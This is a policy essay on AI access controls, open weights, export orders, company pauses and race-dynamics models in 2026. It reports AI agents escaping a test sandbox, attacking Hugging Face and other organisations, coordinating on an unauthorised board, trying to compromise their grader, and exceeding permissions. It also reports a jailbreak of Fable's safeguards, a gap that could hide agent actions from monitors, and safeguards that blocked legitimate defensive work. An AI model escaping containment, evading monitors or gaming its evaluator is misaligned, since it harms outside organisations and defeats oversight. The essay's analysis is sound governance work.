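The argument that open weights prevent concentration of power is stronger for everyday dependence on a provider, which can raise its prices, read its customers' data or refuse them service, than for the power of whoever holds the best model. The strongest models stay closed for months, and by Hedlin's figures an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, so a free copy of a very large model is of limited use to a country with few servers. Anthropic worries most that authoritarian states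 will use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people, and says this danger is the same whether or not a model's weights are open. The worst case it describes is a model that a state trains in secret for its army. Publishing a weaker model elsewhere would not help anyone restrain that army, and banning publication would not stop the state from training its model.

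An incident in July 2026 supports the argument that open weights help defenders. Hugging Face's security team asked leading closed models to help analyse an ongoing attack, which turned out to come from OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute. Cato cites the same incident but wrongly names Claude as the attacker. A closed provider could fix this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version of its model, but it would then decide which defenders to trust.

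The debate over security often mixes the question of whether a model's user is protected with the question of whether other people are protected from that user. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, which is plausible if security means protecting the user. In 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that OpenAI's open-weight model resisted hijacking, in which an outsider takes over an AI agent, at least as well as every DeepSeek model the center tested. But this resistance does not protect outsiders from an owner who has retrained the model to attack them. Cato observes that open models now perform at more than 90% of the level of closed ones, which makes them more useful and their misuse more serious.

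The case for restriction rests on this second danger and on the fact that publishing too early is worse than waiting too long. Waiting too long means that users lose a few months with a better model, while publishing too early leaves the people whom attackers target with the model no remedy. A restriction could be narrower than a ban, which even Anthropic's chief executive rejects. It would let developers publish any model whose dangerous abilities are already freely available, and hold back one that would be the first to make such an ability public. Most releases would be allowed because few would be the first to do so.

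The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade that would make American companies publish more. The leading laboratories want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, the institute would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone copying the laboratories' best work, and the institute admits that these conditions may leave only a narrow range of suitable models. As long as Chinese companies publish everything they build, an American model of about the same ability adds little danger. If Chinese companies continue to hold models back, the same model could be the first to make a dangerous ability public,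 so the evaluators would need the power to stop a scheduled release.

Hedlin would rather the government pay for safer open models than compel their release. It would commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also expects that the United States and China will find it easier to agree on common standards if both publish frontier models, because each would be restraining its own companies. If only China publishes them, American proposals for limits may look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

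## Claude Mythos and Fable: who received access and who could cut it off

A developer controls a model that runs on its own servers, and any government that can give the developer orders can use that control too. In April 2026 Anthropic chose which organisations would be the first to use Claude Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals everywhere from the model's successors.

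### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page attributes its hacking ability to its programming ability, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find flaws in it. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found about 500 zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in open-source programs. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands of flaws and write exploits for them. Anthropic therefore withheld it from the public and gave it first to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

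Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

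Anthropic says it started with large software makers because many other organisations depend on their code. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, companies that never used Mythos Preview become safer too. But this does nothing for a program that a bank or ministry wrote for its own use. The selection also had commercial effects. JPMorganChase competes with banks that had no access, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security to companies that might have preferred to use the model themselves.

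### Foreign institutions in the queue

Britain's AISI was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos Preview, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Most other foreign institutions had to wait. Several American banks had the model by 21 April, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026), which cited three people familiar with the matter. TNW reports that later that month the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, publicly urged the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks could not realistically test their systems against an attacker who had the model unless they had it too. Politico interviewed eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, though it could not test the model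 either, according to The Decoder.

Diplomacy may have helped some applicants. Three Japanese banks reportedly gained access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. European institutions looked for other suppliers. The French company Mistral was reportedly in talks with banks about a similar model, and OpenAI said it would give the EU access to its latest model.

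In late May Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 2 June it announced about 150 further members in more than 15 countries, many in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic had to ask the US government for special permission to share the model with the EU, and the government generally opposed sharing it with foreigners, according to HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*. ENISA therefore needed approval from a foreign company and a foreign government, and had no vote in either.

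### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers blocked requests that might help a hacker but also blocked many harmless requests. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warns companies that their software might be sending requests to Fable 5 automatically, so a business could lose a function it hadn't known depended on the model.

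The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the flaws, and every model it tested reproduced the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had objected on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the same standard would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

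Officials gave a different account. The administration claimed that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

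Without the government's evaluation, outsiders have only Anthropic's tests of its own product. If those tests are right, the order removed almost no hacking ability from the world, since foreigners could still use Opus 4.8 or download Kimi K2.7. The government could still have had a reason to act, because a bypass found within days of release might have been the first of many. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Pausing a hosted model to look for one is an example of the value of waiting. But that argument supports a short pause for everyone, with a stated test for ending it. It doesn't explain why Commerce tried to cut off only foreign users, regardless of who was likely to misuse the model.

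### Is an answer an export?

The legal basis for the order was uncertain too. Commerce used its power to tell a company privately that a particular transaction now needs an export licence. It cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

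Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules already address a similar case. Giving a foreigner the runnable version of a program doesn't count as this kind of export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

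The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so this case may not settle whether the order was lawful. Its legality made little practical difference in June, because Anthropic complied on the day it received the order, long before a judge could have ruled.

### Getting the models back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that the list included around 100 American organisations. The exemption also covered foreign nationals who worked for them. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first, presumably because the government could see who was using it. Fable remained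 unavailable to the public.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the purpose of the order is unclear. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, computing power for its research and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

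Axios noted after the partial restoration that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. Lutnick later wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic had claimed to be doing this all along. Lutnick never published a test that other developers could apply to their own models. In September, organisations from both the left and the right asked the administration to publish its AI security framework, which it had declined to do, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

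To make such decisions more predictable, Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much ability a method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on added ability. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least be arguing about the same facts, but governments would need an outside judge before they could rely on a scale written by developers and their business partners.

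The official procedure remains voluntary. An executive order of 2 June tells federal agencies to set up a system in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a member of the House committee asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had tools to limit a model's spread. The June order therefore works as a threat behind the voluntary system. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that OpenAI soon felt similar pressure and limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, reportedly at the government's request. It also argues that restrictions imposed just before release do not slow the development of more capable models.

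### After the controls

Fable's return did little to help foreign institutions that wanted Mythos. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over its international partners. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic had proposed access, but it did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AISI had tested every earlier major model before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no reason, and British officials feared that American laboratories were becoming protectionist.

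Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck told ITPro that security managers around the world had become wary of hosted models that could vanish from the market, and were more interested in sovereign AI, meaning systems under their own country's control. He works for a vendor and offered no figures, but the reasoning is sound. The order lasted only 18 days, but the next one could last longer. Fear of such interruptions also makes open weights more appealing.

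OpenAI similarly split access to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) declared it OpenAI's first model at the Critical level of cyber risk, the highest in the company's safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full abilities.

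OpenAI was quicker to work with Europe. ENISA was testing both companies' models by 11 September, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The release of OpenAI's Astra had begun only eight days earlier, while negotiations over Mythos had taken five months. OpenAI deserves less credit for this speed if ENISA received only the public version. Still, the comparison suggests that European agencies benefit from having two suppliers, though both answer to the same government.

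### What defenders did with the time

Restricting access to a model that can hack gives defenders time to fix their software, but it also lets a privileged group protect itself before everyone else. A wide release ends that advantage but gives attackers the model at the same time as defenders. Which option is better depends on how quickly defenders can use a head start to get fixes installed.

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May, but the company did not say how many they had fixed in total.

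Progress on open-source software was much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and foundations that maintain it, and they had fixed 75. This was partly because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Several maintainers were also already overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of fixes strange and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain.

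Anthropic (2026) has since published running totals for the open-source work, covering flaws of every severity that any of its models found in the year to 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
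| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had thus fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them, and in May they had fixed 14% of the serious ones. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the backlog was clearing. Even if maintainers had made all 629 fixes after the May update, they would need more than three years at that pace to deal with the rest. The true position is probably somewhat better, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers make quietly, and some of the reports that skipped outside review will be false alarms. But it could be worse if many users haven't installed the fixes.

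Anthropic has partly answered Schneier's complaint. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, and then reveals the details once the period for confidential repair is over. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the finding since publishing it. This makes it harder to invent discoveries afterwards, but outsiders still can't judge the thousands of findings whose details remain secret.

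The figures weaken the case both for restricting access and for widening it. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, or December 2026 at the earliest. On the November count, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported would still be there for those models to find. Keeping Mythos from attackers gave defenders time, but the maintainers of shared software could use little of it. Wider access would not have helped them much either, because more people searching for flaws would have sent more reports to the same volunteers.

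Organisations with their own code and the engineers to repair it lose the most from exclusion. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security service, users patched over 2,100 flaws with the publicly available Opus 4.7, which Anthropic attributes largely to companies repairing their own software. A European bank could likewise have used Mythos Preview in April to fix programs that no Glasswing partner would ever examine. The Bundesbank therefore had a stronger case than a general appeal to fairness would suggest, and the strongest argument for a small first group, that its repairs protect everyone, applies least to such a bank.

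### Sharing results without sharing the model

In August, Anthropic began to offer some of the benefits of Mythos to people who could not use it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers can have Mythos 5 scan software they own. They receive a description of each flaw and a suggested repair, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Security companies are building the model into their own products in the same way. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, which addresses the shortage of repairs more directly than wider access to the model would.

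This arrangement eases the dilemma but does not remove it, because an attacker could submit a copy of an open-source program that thousands of companies use and receive a list of its flaws. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to notice that the customer was looking for targets. The restriction is still far better than a choice between full access and none, since a bank that wants its own code repaired does not need a general hacking tool.

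Direct access has also widened. Security teams can now apply to a verification programme, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), down from $25 for Mythos Preview. An application process is fairer than a list drawn up in private if applicants can learn why they were rejected and challenge the decision. But the company still sets the criteria, and it is still working with the US government to expand access for critical infrastructure. The company and the government can therefore still cut off the people they admit.

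### Europe's power to keep a model out

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had its own enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model to evaluate it. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

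The Commission's power to exclude a model can protect Europeans from one they consider dangerous, but the Bundesbank had complained that Europeans couldn't get access to a model. Withdrawing Fable 5 would have cut off European customers, as Commerce had done in June. The threat of withdrawal gives the Commission some leverage, because Anthropic earns money from Fable in Europe. But carrying out the threat would harm European businesses, and Washington could still forbid Anthropic to provide Mythos in exchange for keeping Fable on the European market.

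The power to request access looks more useful, since Fable 5 is on sale in Europe and shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. But it exists to let the Commission check compliance and investigate systemic risks, and it doesn't entitle a bank to use the model to search its own software. ENISA received Mythos 5 about five weeks after both powers took effect, but Bloomberg's report describes lobbying and months of negotiation and doesn't mention the use of either power.

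## Company pauses and promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department and the European Commission act mainly on models that already exist. A developer can act earlier, without anyone's permission, by pausing a model's training or by not releasing the finished model. A pause is also easy to undo. But only the company that pauses makes the sacrifice, while its rivals keep working and share the benefit of any lower risk.

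### When holding back pays

Whether holding back makes sense depends on how dangerous a developer believes racing to be. Suppose that two developers compete for a prize worth 10. If both hold back, they work safely and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5. A developer that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, their chances are even again. But racing by either of them brings a probability p of disaster, which destroys the prize and costs each of them 10. If p is 10%, a developer can expect these payoffs:

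| Danger of 10% | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 5 | −1 |
| Developer races | 8 | 3.5 |

Racing pays more in both columns, so both developers race, and each ends up with 3.5 instead of the 5 it would have had if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because of the commitment problem. If p is 40%, the payoffs change:

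| Danger of 40% | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 5 | −4 |
| Developer races | 2 | −1 |

Now a developer does best to hold back if its rival does, and to race only if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's example of hunters who catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. At 40% danger, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. At 30% danger it would need to be about 78% sure, and at 60% only 22% sure.

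In this example the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once p passes 25%. The threshold falls as the disaster gets worse. If each developer lost 90 instead of 10, a danger of 5% would be enough. People close to the industry disagree about p by far more than that. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. President Trump has called such fears a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

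Disagreement of this kind can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. If one developer puts the danger at 10% and the other puts it at 40%, the optimist races whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist expects this and races too, because its payoff is −1 if it races and −4 if it pauses alone. The lower estimate of danger therefore determines what both developers do, much as in the unilateralist's curse, even if the pessimist sincerely promises to pause.

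### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) treats caution as a matter of degree. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which turns out well with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

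If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1, which is full safety. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. Below that cap, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves the safety level, while a larger μ raises it.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake it only by accepting a level at least Δ lower. Overtaking would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity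 of 0.5, it runs a 60% risk of disaster. The table gives the average risk from these formulas when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger, as one would expect. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that teams also become more reckless as they learn more about each other's capabilities, or even about their own. Two teams that know they are evenly matched can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race. Teams without this information choose a level of safety suited to an average race.

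The model simplifies a good deal by assuming a single contest with one winner, in which teams can't negotiate or learn from small accidents along the way. In the model, a race with fewer teams is also safer, a conclusion that favors the teams already in it. But the result that a leader can be cautious in proportion to its lead bears directly on company policy.

### The promises of 2023 to 2025

The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The companies promised testing and openness more than restraint. Anthropic went further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set safeguards for each level. If its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities, the company would pause training until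 it had improved the safeguards.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds for severe risk in advance and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, was accountable for them through its own internal governance, and could revise them if they became inconvenient.

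OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. This policy is reasonable in a stag hunt, where holding back while a rival races gives the worst payoff. But one careless developer could lead OpenAI to lower its standards, and OpenAI alone would judge whether the conditions were met.

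Anthropic dropped its own pledge in February 2026, after 29 months, when it rewrote the policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is nearly the leader's strategy in the race model. A company that follows it will be cautious when it is well ahead and least cautious in a close race, when danger is highest in the model. The old pledge was valuable because it also applied in a close race.

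### The agents that left the laboratory

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that its systems had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers had probably been its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how about 1,200 agents escaped from the test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

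OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Its engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July, according to an account published on 21 September by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise that account. At one point OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

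An OpenAI agent had earlier opened files on an Australian health portal. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* also lists Australian and Canadian government systems among those that OpenAI's models reached. These organisations had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' activity since July and that by 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Some may therefore have waited months to hear about it.

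After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and gained access to real organisations' live systems.

These were internal deployments. Only stopping the tests, or containing them properly, would have protected Hugging Face from an unreleased model. A rule about what companies may release, or the power to withdraw a product from the market, would not have helped.

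### The pauses

Both companies did stop some of their work in the following weeks.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, aimed at deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Hacking evaluations with outside parties, and the riskier environments for reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training environments, announced on 31 August |
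| OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, as Reuters reported on 28 September |

According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), OpenAI shifted resources towards safety as part of the August pause. The pause did not delay its next product for long, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped work on its most capable models. OpenAI made a separate decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

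OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the pause. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

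One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that many web systems use. Its developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released one. The eleven-day wait therefore led to repairs inside OpenAI and at least one that protects people outside it.

It is harder to say whether the repairs were sufficient. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had been training again for three weeks. It had decided alone when the danger was over and told the public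 afterwards.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop valuable work at short notice and survive. They are weaker evidence that developers will stop to protect others. After July, OpenAI had its own reasons to fear another escape, including lawsuits, investigations and damage to its systems, so its interests matched the public's. A danger that threatened only outsiders, or that built up without a visible accident, would not put the same pressure on the company.

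### From a staff letter to embedded evaluators

In July, before the attack became an argument for slowing down, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. The signatories were describing a prisoner's dilemma that their own companies faced. The statement did not commit any company to anything, so there was nothing to check or enforce.

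Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and because a more capable swarm with the same tendencies as OpenAI's agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He now argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, a much longer delay than OpenAI's two pauses in training, which totalled about 25 days.

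Amodei proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives a team from outside, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that the team can check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
- Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
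- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on the day the essay was published. Elon Musk also approved of the essay. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding new abilities from the public would not have helped Hugging Face.

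Evaluators can check a company's promises but can't enforce them. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood found weaknesses that the company had missed, and they could publish them, but they had no power to delay the restart of training until someone had verified the repairs. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, and METR has no such authority behind it.

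In a stag hunt, a developer holds back if it is confident enough that its rival is holding back. A bare promise can't supply that confidence, but a trusted evaluator inside the rival's laboratory still could. If the race model is right about information, reports about safeguards would ease the race, while reports about the capabilities of each company's unreleased models would intensify it. An evaluator with an employee's access will know about both and should be careful to publish only what it learns about safeguards.

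*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November. Amodei now wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get ahead in AI. He also admits that when a careful company takes the lead, it speeds up the whole field, which is a real drawback of Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example from the frontier.

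### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. News reports refer to the one-page document by either half of its title. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models and keep them from unintentionally hacking other systems, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

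The layers address the events of the summer quite directly, and the commitment to outside auditors extends part of Amodei's proposal to companies that had not accepted it. The accord does not commit anyone to pause. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Enforcement is weak at every layer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump himself called it "morally binding". It names no government auditor or common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could pass very different tests and both claim to comply. The board committee is the only body with real power over the company, because directors can order managers to act. But directors owe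 their duties to the company and its shareholders, and Hugging Face had no seat on OpenAI's board.

Existing law might give the accord a little force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and for years it has used this power against firms that broke their own published privacy policies. It could conceivably do the same to a developer that advertised its compliance with the accord but ignored it. However, it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague promise, and the Cato Institute complains that no agency is responsible for judging compliance and that no threshold defines a breach.

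Cato worries more about what the government might do without such rules. Emil Michael, the vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said that the administration would probably reimpose export controls on a company that does not "cooperate". The companies saw in June how quickly such an order can take effect. The threat could make them take a voluntary accord seriously, but the administration could use it just as effectively against a company that had kept every promise and annoyed the president. Predictable enforcement would need a published standard, and the companies are to write the standards themselves at regular meetings.

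### Is a joint slowdown legal?

American antitrust law makes it risky for competing AI companies to agree to slow development. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly reduces this risk by making courts weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and by limiting damages if the members notify the government. But Congress wrote the act for companies that do research together, so it may not protect companies that agree to delay some of their research.

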